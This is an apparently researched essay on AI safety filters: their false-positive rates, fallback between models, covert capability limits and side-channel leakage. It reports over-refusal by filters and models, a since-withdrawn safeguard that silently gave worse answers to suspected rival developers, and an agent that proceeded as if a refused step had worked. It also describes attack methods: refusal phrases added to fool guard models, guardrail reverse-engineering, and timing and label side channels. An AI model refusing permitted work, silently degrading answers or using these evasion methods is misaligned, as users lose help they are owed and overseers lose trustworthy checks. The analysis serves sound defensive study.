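Fable 5.1 followed on September 1. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity, but later describes the change as about 60% fewer interventions per session for users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Those are different quantities unless every intervention is a mistake. The announcement also describes August's 85% figure as a drop in flags on harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine, whereas the August post had counted all biology fallbacks.

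The newest version, Fable 5.2, came out on November 9. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests. Anthropic says its safeguards are as strong as the previous model's. Multiplying the three reductions together would be a mistake, because one covers biology, one covers cybersecurity and one covers blocked requests in general.

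### Fewer flags or a better filter?

A filter can produce fewer flags without getting better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. In the example with a million requests, going from 5,000 false positives to 2,000 is a 60% reduction. Raising the threshold could achieve this, but might lower the number of harmful requests caught from 95 to 80. A retrained filter might achieve the same reduction and still catch 95. Discarding 60% of flags at random would also cut false positives by 60%, but the filter would then catch 38 harmful requests.

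An operator can also narrow the rules so that some requests no longer count as misuse. This accounts for part of the improvement in Fable 5.1. Anthropic now lets the model look for vulnerabilities in source code, though not write exploits for them, so some requests that used to trigger the filter correctly are now allowed. The policy change may be sensible, but it doesn't show how well the filter distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones.

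Better evidence comes from a test in Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1. The company sampled cybersecurity traffic from two older Claude models and had a language model pick out the sessions that were purely defensive, such as fixing known flaws or responding to a break-in. Fable 5.1's filter blocked significantly fewer of these sessions than Fable 5's did, but more than Opus 5's. Since the filter was never meant to stop defensive work, the new rules on finding vulnerabilities probably explain little of the difference.

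Blocking fewer harmless requests is an improvement only if the filter doesn't also miss more harmful ones, and Anthropic has published less about misses than about wrongful blocks. Its August post on biology gives no miss rate. For cybersecurity, the system card reports that Fable 5.1's filter flagged all the harmful examples in the test. A slightly worse later version could also flag them all, and a fixed set of examples doesn't measure how well the filter handles people who try new ways to get past it.

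Anthropic therefore also ran an automated attacker, which could send up to 400 messages per attempt and start again from an earlier point when blocked. Fable 5.1 resisted it about as well as Fable 5. Paid outside testers also tried. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and over 6,500 requests without getting a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. An automated attacker built by the security company Gray Swan got useful information on 2 of 100 dual-use questions and none of 100 harmful ones. These results make it unlikely that Anthropic cut false positives in cybersecurity simply by letting a lot of attacks through, but they don't give a miss rate for real traffic.

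The rate at which a filter misses harmful requests in real use would be very hard to measure. An operator can estimate the false-positive rate by having people read a few hundred flagged requests, but missed requests are scattered among everything the filter passed. In the first example, there are 5 among about 995,000, so a reviewer would have to read roughly 200,000 requests to find one. This is one reason companies can announce precise reductions in false positives but have to rely on tests to estimate missed requests.

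### How to measure over-refusal

Researchers measure over-refusal in two ways, which can give very different results. The first is a benchmark of harmless prompts that look harmful, such as XSTest. XSTest also includes unsafe prompts, because a filter that flags nothing would get a perfect score on the safe ones.

Scores on such a benchmark don't show how often a filter blocks ordinary users. If a filter flags 20% of the tricky prompts, and prompts like those make up 1% of traffic, they add only 0.2 percentage points to its overall false-positive rate. The benchmark is more useful for comparing filters and for finding the topics they get wrong.

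Refusal rates also depend on which parts of the system are tested. Anthropic has a set of harmless prompts on sensitive subjects, covering 16 policy areas in seven languages. Fable 5.1 refused none of them when a program called it directly, and 0.34% in the Claude app, where a system prompt adds safety instructions. With those instructions, 99.5% of harmful requests got a harmless reply, up from 94.7%, which seems worth the extra refusals. But Anthropic ran these tests without the filters it uses in production, and the same system card says those filters block some harmless requests on purpose. The 0% therefore doesn't show that Fable 5.1 almost never turns down a harmless request in production.

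The second method is to run a filter on real traffic and count what it flags. When harmful requests are rare, nearly all flags are false positives, so the flag rate is close to the false-positive rate. The 2025 paper *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that Anthropic's filters raised the refusal rate on production traffic by 0.38 percentage points. Cunningham and colleagues report a rate of 0.05% for their 2026 system. Per million requests, that is a fall from about 3,800 to about 500.

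Both papers are about filters for a narrow range of dangerous topics. A filter that covers most of biology will flag far more, so 0.05% is the wrong rate to expect from Fable. An average over all traffic also doesn't show who gets blocked. If one user in 2,000 is a virologist and the filter flags everything virologists ask, the overall rate can be 0.05% while the product is useless to them. A count of flags can also miss changes that users never see, such as the covert limits on Fable 5 that Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*.

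### Guard models that rely on surface cues

Some false positives occur because filters react to words instead of meaning. The practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief found that terms central to defensive work often triggered Fable 5's fallback. One was "CVE", the label defenders constantly use for entries in a public catalogue of known software flaws.

The same tendency can make a filter miss harm. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) examined guard models that check replies, starting with two widely used training datasets. In one, WildGuardMix, all 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts were labelled "unharmful". In the other, only 114 of 19,750 refusals were labelled "harmful". A model trained on such data could learn to treat any reply containing a refusal as safe, whatever else the reply contains.

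To test this, the researchers took replies labeled harmful in human-checked test sets and added a stock refusal phrase, leaving the rest unchanged. They counted how often at least one of three such phrases changed a guard model's verdict from harmful to unharmful. As a control, they added three sentences that were not refusals, such as a fact about geography. They tested nine guard models from six families. The table shows the results on 282 harmful replies for the five models whose training data they knew something about.

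| Guard model | Harmful replies caught before any change | Verdicts that flipped after a refusal phrase | Verdicts that flipped after a control sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard-7B | 67.4% | 37.7% | 0.7% |
| GuardReasoner-1B | 74.1% | 21.7% | 5.0% |
| GuardReasoner-8B | 75.5% | 16.0% | 5.7% |
| Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2 8B | 71.3% | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | 64.9% | 4.9% | 3.6% |

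The percentages are shares of all the harmful replies, so WildGuard-7B missed more than half of those it had previously caught. The control sentences had almost no effect on it, so the model wasn't confused by just any added text. The more complete a refusal was, the more verdicts it flipped, while a fragment that shared words with a refusal but didn't refuse anything flipped none. This means the model was responding to the idea of refusal, not just to single words.

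The two Nemotron models at the bottom were trained on a different data set, Aegis2. It includes 5,200 added safe replies that offer other help, explain the danger or change the subject, so a refusal was no longer the main sign of a safe reply. The training data may explain the difference in results, but the models differ in other ways too. Within a model family, smaller versions were generally more easily misled than larger ones.

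Models sometimes refuse a request and then help anyway, even outside the experiment. In tests without filters, Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 sometimes declined a request about illegal drugs and then gave related practical detail. A guard model that judged the reply by its refusal would let the detail through as well.

Moving the threshold doesn't fix a fault like this, because the filter is giving weight to the wrong feature, but better training examples may. Feng and colleagues also suppressed a small number of components that seemed to carry the shortcut in each of seven guard models, without retraining them. Flipped verdicts fell from 16.4% to 3.4% on average, and the models stayed about as good at recognising real refusals. Anthropic's rewritten biology rules address the opposite mistake with training examples that separate harmless uses from the dangerous ones they resemble.

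### What a wrong flag costs

A false positive leaves the user with no answer or a weaker one. Mythos is the same model as Fable with looser filters, so comparing their scores roughly shows how much weaker the results are. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, with Opus 4.8 completing the cybersecurity tasks that Fable's filters flagged. The filters are meant to stop some of those tasks, so false positives don't explain the whole five-point gap.

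Averages like this hide much larger losses in particular fields. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, describes attempts by independent organisations to test Fable 5 in June. One of them, Vals AI, scored the model twice, once with Opus 4.8 answering the flagged questions and once with every refusal counted as a failure. The overall score fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%, but on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the score fell from 93.18% to 55.56% and the model's rank from second to 94th. Vals AI also found that the filters refused nearly all questions about biology and cybersecurity.

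These are exam questions with known answers, and few would help anyone build a weapon. They are a fair example of what a very broad filter stops. Counting a refusal as a failure exaggerates the loss for people who have fallback switched on, but programmers who called the model directly got a refusal unless they had set up a fallback.

The filters also made it hard to tell which model the testers had measured. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, the system turned away about 35% of tasks, sometimes switching models partway through. The evaluators had to separate the tasks that Fable had done alone from those that Opus had finished. Artificial Analysis accepted results that mixed the two models, with Opus answering roughly 8% of tasks. The ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its verified tests because Anthropic wanted to keep all prompts for 30 days, partly to improve its filters, and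 the foundation did not want to hand over its private questions. Buyers therefore had less independent evidence when deciding whether to pay for the new model.

Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between models, told Axios that his users wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of the interventions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*). This is one supplier's account of his own customers, and his business benefits when people spread their requests over several models. But it fits with Anthropic's efforts to reduce the flags.

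Anthropic replies to these complaints that it had no narrower filter available in June. It says that starting with a very broad biology classifier let it release Fable 5 while it worked on a better one, and that waiting would have delayed the model by weeks or months. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi makes the same case from the user's side, and argues that without the broad filter, someone who gets Opus in 5% of cases would have had it every time, because a 1% rate wasn't yet an option.

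The timing supports this. The improved biology filter arrived 59 days after the launch. People who never asked about biology had the stronger model for about 40 of those days, all except the suspension in June. For most of them, an early release with a crude filter was clearly better than waiting. Biologists gained little, but with fallback on they were mostly no worse off than before, apart from Fable's higher price. Vetted organisations can now apply for Mythos with looser filters, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

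The argument is weaker for a filter that only refuses, since the user gets nothing in place of the blocked answer. It also relies on Anthropic's claim that it could not have built the narrower filter sooner, which outsiders can't check. It justifies a wide margin only while work on a better filter continues. The customer who asks about product 417 and milk can put up with a clumsy filter for a few weeks if the pharmacy would otherwise have had no assistant, but that doesn't justify blocking the question once the pharmacy has a filter that can distinguish it from a question about the recall.

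## How does a filter change the main model's answers?

A filter can replace the main model's answer with one from another model, or it can alter the main model while the answer is being written. A replacement comes from a model whose abilities are usually public, and the system can label the answer as a replacement. An altered answer looks like any other, but it comes from a modified version of the main model that outsiders usually can't test. The pharmacy assistant's vague advice to ask a pharmacist about food and drink was an altered answer.

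### Fallback in Claude's apps

Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that if a classifier fires, the app blocks Claude Fable's answer and runs the same request on an Opus model in the same conversation. Opus 5 handles requests about biology, chemistry or the development of leading language models, and the older Opus 4.8 handles those about offensive hacking. The user sees a notice that the model has switched, and a label on the reply shows which model wrote it.

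After the switch, the app stays on Opus for the rest of the conversation unless the user changes it back. Even then, the filter still reads the flagged message and may flag it again, so Anthropic suggests editing that message first. A user who doesn't edit it can end up with the weaker model for later, unrelated questions. Opus also has its own filters, and if they block the request too, the user gets no answer.

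At Fable's launch, Anthropic called an answer from Opus "a far better experience than an outright refusal". The user probably loses nothing on an easy question, such as the one about milk. Users lose more on hard questions, which are the reason people pay for the stronger model.

### A refusal by default for programmers

Programmers who call Fable directly get no automatic fallback. The refusal arrives with the web status code 200, which normally means success, and it may contain no text. A program that checks only for error codes won't detect the refusal. In *What Anthropic Didn't Say About Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, cozypet describes an agent that carries on as if the refused step had worked. Anthropic advises developers to log every refusal and every fallback answer, and to set an alert for any gap between the two counts.

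A developer can turn on fallback with one setting. Anthropic's system then either chooses a model based on the category of the refusal or tries up to three models in the order the developer listed them. After a switch, it usually sends later requests in that conversation straight to the fallback model for about an hour, which avoids paying for attempts that the filter would probably block.

If the fallback model has reached its usage limit, the developer still gets the refusal. The fallback setting also doesn't apply to model calls made by an agent's tools, so a helper agent can be refused even when the main agent has a fallback. A false positive can also cost money. Anthropic doesn't charge for cybersecurity refusals when Fable has written nothing, but it does charge for such refusals in biology. Its stated reason is that it measures few false positives in biology.

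### A switch in the middle of a task

An agent may work for hours, and a filter can fire at any step. If it stops a streamed reply partway, the fallback model continues from the fragment without Fable's private reasoning or any unfinished tool calls from that reply. If the reply isn't streamed, the system leaves out the partial text, and the fallback model answers without it.

Opus therefore takes over with the text Fable has written, but not always the reasons behind it. For example, Fable might be reorganising the pharmacy's stock database, with a plan in its reasoning to leave one table until last because the tills depend on it. If that plan never appeared in Fable's visible text, Opus may change that table next.

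Results in Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 give a rough idea of the cost. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, an older version of the coding test on which the company later compared Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Mythos 5 scored 88.0% and Opus 4.8 scored 82.7%. Fable 5 scored 84.3%, and in 20.9% of its runs a filter fired and Opus did the rest of the task. If the uninterrupted runs had gone as well as Mythos's and the others as well as Opus's, Fable would have scored

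$$0.791 \times 88.0 + 0.209 \times 82.7 \approx 86.9\%$$

The actual score was 2.6 points lower. Losing the reasoning at the handover could explain this, but the filters may also have fired mostly on tasks that are unusually hard for Opus. With 445 runs per model, a gap of this size could also be due to chance. A better test would compare runs on the flagged tasks in which Opus takes over partway with runs on the same tasks in which it starts from the beginning.

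### Altering the model that writes the answer

Fable 5 had a safeguard, since withdrawn, that silently gave worse answers to users suspected of building rival models. The model's original system card, quoted in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026), listed three methods for doing this: prompt modification, steering vectors and parameter-efficient fine-tuning. Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

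In prompt modification, the system adds hidden text to the user's prompt, such as "Answer only in general terms". This needs no training and works on any model that follows instructions. But the model may apply the instruction to everything in the message. If a customer asks about milk and also about a missed dose, a filter that is triggered by the first question can make both answers vague. Chrabąszcz and colleagues' safety reminder, when added to every prompt, also made one model refuse more harmless requests.

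A steering vector shifts the model's activations, the numbers that probes read. Developers can find one by averaging the activations for examples that show some trait, such as vague answers, and subtracting the average for examples that don't. While the model writes, the system adds a multiple of the result:

$$x' = x + \alpha v$$

Here $x$ holds the activations at one layer, $v$ is the steering vector and $\alpha$ sets its strength. Steering has side effects because the same activations also encode other information. If the model represents another property, such as confidence, along a direction $u$, steering changes that property by $\alpha\,(u \cdot v)$, which is zero only if the two directions are at right angles. Steering towards vagueness about computer chips can therefore also make the model less confident or less fluent, and strong steering can make the text incoherent. These effects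 can be large. Chrabąszcz and colleagues' always-on steering made one model refuse more than half of harmless prompts.

Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small add-on and leaves the model's own weights alone. In the common version called LoRA, the system replaces a table of weights $W$ with

$$W' = W + BA$$

where $B$ and $A$ are two much thinner tables. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With a thickness of 16, the add-on has 2 × 4,096 × 16, or about 131,000, which is less than 1% as many. That makes it practical to load the add-on only for flagged requests. Requests without it get exactly the original model. But training rarely affects only the topic of the examples. An add-on trained to give poor answers about AI chips may also give poor answers about ordinary electronics, and a student whose homework question triggers the filter would get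 them.

All of these methods can also do more damage than their designers intend. Anthropic reports that early prototypes of its safeguard caused repeated failures in the model's reasoning. When a filter wrongly flags a question and the fallback is visible, the user can rephrase the question or go elsewhere. If the system alters the model silently, the user may think a poor answer is the best the model can do.

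### Instructions that change ordinary answers

Many operators put rules about secrecy or safety in the main model's system prompt, which alters the model all the time, even when no filter fires. *Gandalf the Red* (Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues, 2025) measured how such rules affect ordinary answers. Most of the researchers work at the security company Lakera, which runs the online game Gandalf. Players try to get a chatbot to reveal a password that its system prompt tells it to protect.

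To test usability, the researchers sent 1,000 ordinary prompts from a public collection of chats to the same models under different system prompts. Each system prompt contained a password. One gave no instruction to protect it. Another added a sentence telling the model never to reveal it. A third added a long list of rules and examples, including an instruction to answer ordinary questions normally. The table compares replies under the protective prompts with those under the unprotected one. The maximum similarity score is 1.

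| Model and instructions | Ordinary prompts wrongly refused | Median reply length, relative to no protection | Median similarity to the unprotected reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, one sentence | 0.3% | 98.2% | 0.962 |
| GPT-4, long rules | 0.2% | 85.2% | 0.933 |
| GPT-4o, one sentence | 0.2% | 96.0% | 0.967 |
| GPT-4o, long rules | 0.0% | 89.2% | 0.953 |

Under the long rules, GPT-4 refused only about one ordinary prompt in 500, but its typical reply was 15% shorter. Counting only refusals would therefore make the rules seem almost harmless to users.

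It is less certain that the replies got worse, since the researchers did not grade them and a shorter answer can be a better one. Two replies from the same model to the same prompt also differ somewhat, so a similarity score just below 1 is weak evidence that the rules changed the reply. One of the examples in the long rules answers a question about the light bulb in a single short sentence, which could encourage brevity on any subject. The researchers would have needed to test an equally long prompt about something else to separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of length. The test does show that rules about a password changed answers to unrelated questions. The models were from 2024, and newer ones may be less affected.

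The same data allow a comparison with a separate filter. When the researchers combined the one-sentence instruction with a word check, GPT-4 wrongly refused 3.4% of ordinary prompts, mainly because the check blocked any message containing "password" or "secret". Its other replies were nearly normal length. Under the long rules, it refused only 0.2% of ordinary prompts, but the typical reply was 15% shorter. The better choice depends on how much useful content the shorter replies lose. It also depends on the model, since the older GPT-3.5 refused 5.6% of ordinary prompts under the long rules.

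The pharmacy can avoid part of this problem by not telling its main model about the recall. The model then needs no instruction to keep it secret. If something in a stock file leads the model to mention a recall, an output filter can still catch the reply.

### Training the main model for its filter

Developers can also train the main model for use with a particular filter, commonly by rewarding it for replies that the filter lets through. *Don't Walk the Line* (Ball and Haupt, 2026) argues that this can teach the model to write replies that score just below the filter's threshold, where the filter makes the most mistakes.

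Their argument starts from the filter's score *t*, which is higher for riskier replies. At a well-chosen threshold, showing a reply and blocking it are equally good. At lower scores showing it becomes the better option, and at higher scores blocking it does. The system as a whole therefore does worst at the threshold, provided that a higher score really does mean a higher risk. Their method, Boundary Guidance, adds a reward for distance from a threshold of 0.5:

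$$R = u + |t - 0.5|$$

where *u* is a separate model's rating of how helpful the reply is. A reply that scores 0.45 earns only 0.05 for distance, and one that scores 0.05 earns 0.45. So does one that scores 0.95, because the filter will easily catch it.

This could make answers blander. Suppose the pharmacy's filter gives 0.40 to any reply that names product 417, and 0.05 to the vague reply "It is best to ask a pharmacist." The plain answer about milk gets 0.10 for distance, and the vague one gets 0.45. The plain answer scores higher overall only if its helpfulness rating is more than 0.35 higher.

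Ball and Haupt tried the method on four models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They used 7,880 training prompts, a mix of jailbreaks, ordinary requests and harmful questions, with the guard model Llama Guard 2 as the filter. GPT-4.1 then graded the replies that got past the filter for helpfulness, from 1 to 4, and harmfulness, from 0 to 3. Blocked replies were given the lowest grade on both scales. The table shows how the grades changed after training.

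| Model | Helpfulness on harmless prompts | Helpfulness on harmful questions | Harmfulness on all prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | −0.18 | +0.12 | −0.09 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +0.06 | −0.18 | −0.15 |
| Gemma 2 9B | +0.11 | −0.20 | −0.03 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | +0.03 | −0.33 | −0.11 |

All four systems became safer. The three larger models gave less help with harmful questions and slightly more with harmless ones, so by this measure their ordinary answers did not become blander.

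Other versions of the experiment gave worse results. When Ball and Haupt removed the helpfulness rating from the reward, the smallest model learned to refuse almost everything, because a refusal is about as far from the threshold as a reply can get. Its helpfulness on harmless prompts fell from 3.14 to 1.24. With a weaker filter, ShieldGemma 2B, and the same simplified reward, the 7B model's overall helpfulness fell from 2.99 to 2.10.

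The results also depended on the grader. When Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the models trained with the simplified reward, overall helpfulness fell by about 0.2 points for the 7B and 9B models, whereas GPT-4.1 had rated the same models as slightly more helpful. Only the 14B model improved in both safety and helpfulness according to both graders.

So Boundary Guidance made the systems safer, but whether it made the middle-sized models blander depends on who is judging. The test could also have missed some blandness, because the researchers limited replies to 96 tokens, about a short paragraph. A model that had stopped giving detailed advice in long answers would have lost few points. The researchers also trained each model only once. They compared it with the untrained version instead of a model trained in the usual way to avoid the filter, so the results don't show that the usual method has the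 fault the researchers describe.

Another risk is that the reward scores a blatantly harmful reply as highly as a clearly safe one. In one variant, the researchers rewarded riskier replies whenever the prompt looked unsafe, hoping the filter would catch them. The filter then blocked 305 of the 14B model's replies, up from 33, but enough other harmful replies got through to nearly double the average harmfulness of what users would see, from 0.14 to 0.27. A model trained to rely on its filter may be a poor choice for an operator who might later change or remove the filter.

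### Comparing answers with and without the filter

A developer can detect effects like these by running the same harmless prompts with the filter on and off, and comparing the quality of the answers as well as the number of refusals. The prompts should resemble what real users ask, and a developer who tests only one kind may badly misjudge the filter's effect. In the tests by Pfister and colleagues, GPT-4 with all the defences combined wrongly refused 1.9% of ordinary prompts but 26.3% of 60 harmless prompts written to look suspicious.

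Testers should run each prompt several times in each condition, because replies vary even when nothing has changed. The difference between two runs without the filter shows how much variation to expect. Graders should then compare the answers without knowing which condition each came from. A blocked request should stay in the comparison with the lowest grade, since leaving it out would hide the filter's most obvious drawback. For the same reason, a fallback answer should count as the answer the user got. Because the two graders in the Boundary Guidance test disagreed, it would also be useful for people to check a sample of any grades a model assigns.

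The number of prompts depends on how small a change the developer wants to find. If *s* is the standard deviation of the differences between paired grades, then an 80% chance of detecting an average change of δ takes roughly

$$n = \left(\frac{2.8\,s}{\delta}\right)^2$$

prompts, at the usual 5% significance level. For a change of 0.1 on a four-point scale, with *s* = 0.8, that is about 500.

Even a large random sample can miss an intervention that affects only a few requests. If a safeguard alters 0.03% of traffic, a random sample of 1,000 requests has about a one in four chance of including an altered answer. The developer therefore has to choose prompts close to the topics the filter covers and report those results separately. Anthropic's own scores show the effect of topic. On SWE-bench Pro, a test of ordinary software repairs, Mythos 5 scored 80.3% and Fable 5 scored 80.0%, a much smaller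 gap than on Terminal-Bench 2.1.

Most outside developers can't turn off a provider's filter, so they can run only part of this comparison. They can remove their own system-prompt rules to see whether the answers improve, and they can measure how fallback models change the results. The testing software from UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, lets a tester run Fable with or without fallback models, though the filter stays on in both cases. Measuring changes inside the main model requires an unaltered version, which few people outside the company can access.

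The pharmacy owns its filter, so it can run the full comparison. It could ask the same question about milk for product 417 and for a similar medicine that isn't under recall, each with the filter on and off. If the answer is a plain "yes" in three cases but advice to ask a pharmacist for 417 with the filter on, the filter is changing a harmless answer without refusing anything.

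## What can be learned from a filter's yes or no?

The pharmacy can switch its filter off and compare the assistant's answers with and without it. A customer can only ask about several products and note which ones the assistant won't discuss, but can still learn something about the recall from that pattern.

If an observer expects a block with probability *p*, and the verdict depends only on the secret, then the verdict yields on average

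$$h(p) = p\log_2\frac{1}{p} + (1-p)\log_2\frac{1}{1-p}$$

bits of information. This is the entropy of the reply. It reaches its maximum of one bit when block and allow are equally likely, and falls to zero when the observer can already predict the verdict.

Suppose the customer knows that the filter blocks one of the 1,000 products but has no idea which. For a question about a single product, *p* is 0.001 and the formula gives about 0.011 bits. Most of that average comes from the small chance of a refusal, which would identify the blocked product. An answer rules out only one product, so a customer who goes through the list one by one needs about 500 questions on average.

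A question yields a full bit when its verdict splits the list of possible secrets in half. Suppose a filter blocks any message that names product 417, one of 1,000 products. A customer could name 500 of them and ask whether milk affects any, and a refusal would mean that the blocked product is among those 500. About ten such verdicts identify it, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. This is the game of twenty questions, and *The entropy of lies* (Dagan, Filmus and colleagues, 2018) explains that the best strategy needs on average between *H* and *H* + 1 questions, where *H* is the entropy of the secret. Here *H* is log₂ 1,000, or about 9.97 bits.

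False positives make a refusal less informative, so a more accurate filter reveals more. If the filter also wrongly blocks 0.5% of questions about other products, a refusal raises the probability that 417 is the secret product from 0.1% to only about 17%. *ICCU* (2026) describes a filter meant to make a model behave as if it had never learned certain material. The filter refused over 93% of questions on the hidden topics and under 4% of general-knowledge questions, so a refusal multiplies the odds that a question touches a hidden topic by more than 23. Someone who thought the odds were even before a refusal would be about 96% sure after it.

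### Rules and thresholds

A filter's verdicts can reveal its rule as well as the secret the rule protects. Yao, Xia and colleagues (*Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack*, 2025) trained a small language model to imitate the visible decisions of ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Qwen3. The copy scored over 0.92 on a measure of how well its rules matched theirs, and the queries cost less than $85. The researchers could observe only each whole system, not its filter alone, so the copy probably also reproduces some of the main models' own refusals.

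A close copy of a filter may still not reveal the secret. If the pharmacy's filter blocks questions about the one recalled product out of 1,000, a copy that allows questions about any single product would agree with it on the other 999 but miss the recall.

An observer may also know the rule, perhaps because the operator published it, but not how strictly the filter applies it. Verdicts on borderline requests reveal more about this than verdicts on plainly harmless ones, which reveal almost nothing because anyone could predict them. Repeated verdicts can also guide automated searches for jailbreaks, as UK AISI found with filters from Anthropic and OpenAI.

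### Labels, delays and fragments

Many systems return more than a yes or no. Suppose the pharmacy's filter puts the label "restricted product information" on every refusal about the secret product, but on only one in ten of its false positives. A refusal with that label raises the probability that 417 is the secret product to about 67%, compared with 17% for a refusal from a filter that gives no labels. A written explanation can reveal even more.

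The form of a refusal can also show which part of the system produced it, as the stop signal for programmers does. This helps honest developers, and Anthropic advises them to track refusals to find problems in their prompts. Even without such a signal, it may be possible to tell where a refusal came from. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) cites work by Hackett and Garraghan, who used status codes, timing and wording to distinguish filter blocks from model refusals. Their method scored 0.98 out of 1 on a measure that counts both missed cases and false alarms, although they first had to fit it to each system.

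Response time can reveal that a filter blocked a request, even when the wording of the reply does not. When an input filter blocks a request, the main model writes nothing, so the refusal often arrives sooner than an answer would. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (2026) compared a language model with and without filters. The model alone usually replied in about 0.3 seconds. With the filters, response times fell into two groups, a faster one for requests that were blocked quickly and a slower one for requests that went through every step.

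In a two-stage filter like the one Cunningham and colleagues built, an exchange sent to the second check may take longer even if that check clears it. A customer wouldn't notice the delay on a question about product 417, but software that times the replies could. If no other product causes the delay, it reveals as much as a refusal. *Whisper Leak* (2025) shows that even an outsider watching encrypted traffic to 28 language models could often pick out conversations on a chosen topic from the size and timing of the data alone.

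A filter that stops a reply partway also reveals where it was triggered. If it was equally likely to stop after any of 100 words, the stopping point carries log₂ 100, or about 6.6, bits of information in addition to what the visible words reveal.

Extra signals like these can greatly reduce the number of queries an attack needs. Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, attacked seven language models to extract their system prompts, get harmful replies or recover deleted text. The attacks took about a thousand queries when only the answers were visible, about a hundred when the system also showed the probabilities of its words, and a few dozen when it showed its full written reasoning. Doubling the information leaked per query roughly halved the number of queries, but only for attacks that adapted to earlier replies. The experiments tested main models, so they support the general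 relationship but don't measure how much a filter's labels leak.

### Filters that reveal training data

*Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues, 2023) was an early demonstration that a filter can leak the data it protects. Language models sometimes memorise passages from their training data and repeat them word for word. GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, had an optional filter to block such output. But if a perfect filter of this kind lets a passage through, the passage can't have been in the training data. If the system writes the passage only when the filter is off, the filter must have matched it to something in the data.

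The researchers used this to work out when GitHub had last collected Copilot's training data. They took several years of changes to a popular open-source project and checked whether Copilot could write each one with the filter on. It could write every change made after October 2021. It could also write some earlier ones, probably because the filter matched text only approximately, but the jump after that date was clear. Other OpenAI models of the time also had an October 2021 cutoff.

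Leaking a date does little harm, so the researchers also simulated a more serious leak. They gave GPT-Neo, a family of open language models, a filter that blocked any 20-token sequence from its training data, and added 1,000 private cryptographic keys to the filter's list. The models hadn't been trained on these keys, so they couldn't have memorised them. The researchers still recovered about 90% of the keys by watching what the filter blocked, using roughly 340,000 queries per key. The success rate was almost the same for models with 125 million and 2.7 billion parameters, as expected if the filter was the source of the leak.

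This attack requires knowing how the secret text begins, which is possible for such keys because they start with a standard header. Differential privacy adds noise during training to limit what a model can reveal about any one training example. It would not protect against the attack, because the filter compares the model's output with the original data, which has no added noise.

A filter can also leak what other users have typed. Some defences keep a shared log of everyone's recent queries and reject any new query that closely resembles one in the log, to catch attackers who spread their work over several accounts. A rejection suggests that somebody else has already sent nearly the same thing. Debenedetti and colleagues tested such a defence on an image classifier, using 1,000 images that simulated users had sent and 1,000 that they had not, and correctly sorted all 2,000. A shared log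 at the pharmacy could reveal that another customer had asked about a particular medicine.

Later work found related leaks in other kinds of filter. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) tested a filter that makes a model refuse questions about deleted data. Ideally, the filtered model would be indistinguishable from one that had never seen the data, but a statistical test distinguished them, with a *p*-value of 0.003 when the deleted set was small and far lower when it was larger. So the refusals can reveal that data was deleted even when they hide the deleted facts.

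*Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control* (2026) examines systems that search every document and then remove results the user isn't allowed to read. The ranking of the remaining results can still depend on word counts from the hidden documents, and the researchers recovered words from those documents that they hadn't known in advance. If the pharmacy's assistant searches its internal files this way, removing the recall notice from the results doesn't fully hide it.

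### Reducing leakage or slowing it

Some defences lower the total amount an observer can ever learn, while others only increase the number of queries or the time needed to learn the same amount.

| Defence | Effect on leakage | Price for honest users |
|---|---|---|
| Same message for every block | Reduces it to the verdict itself | They don't learn why, or how to rephrase |
| Same response time for every request | Removes the timing clue | Everyone waits as long as the slowest case |
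| Limits on repeated queries | Slow it, unless the limit is permanent and people can't open new accounts | People with many questions run out |
| Review across a whole account | Slows it, and can stop a search that reviewers notice | The operator keeps logs, and heavy users can look suspicious |
| New random errors in each verdict | Slow it | More wrongful blocks and more missed harm |
| A fixed set of decoys | Reduces it | Some harmless requests never get an answer |
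| Secrets kept out of the rules | Removes leakage of those secrets through verdicts | The filter can't act on them |

A uniform message does not stop the ten-question search for product 417, because the search uses only the verdicts. Hiding the verdicts too would require giving blocked requests the same reply as ordinary ones. *Access Control for Information-Theoretically Secure Key-Document Stores* (2025) describes a database that does this, so a user whose search fails can't tell whether they lack permission or the search term doesn't exist. The pharmacy could answer questions about 417 with "I have no information about that product", but this would be untrue, and it would hide little unless many other products got the same reply.

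Uniform timing means holding back fast replies until the slowest would have been ready. If a second check takes half a second and only 10% of traffic needs it, the other 90% must still wait that half second. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), a paper on securing language-model agents, recommends giving success and failure the same timing and format. It also suggests adding random delays to make timing less precise. Random delays are a weaker defence because an observer can repeat a request and average them out.

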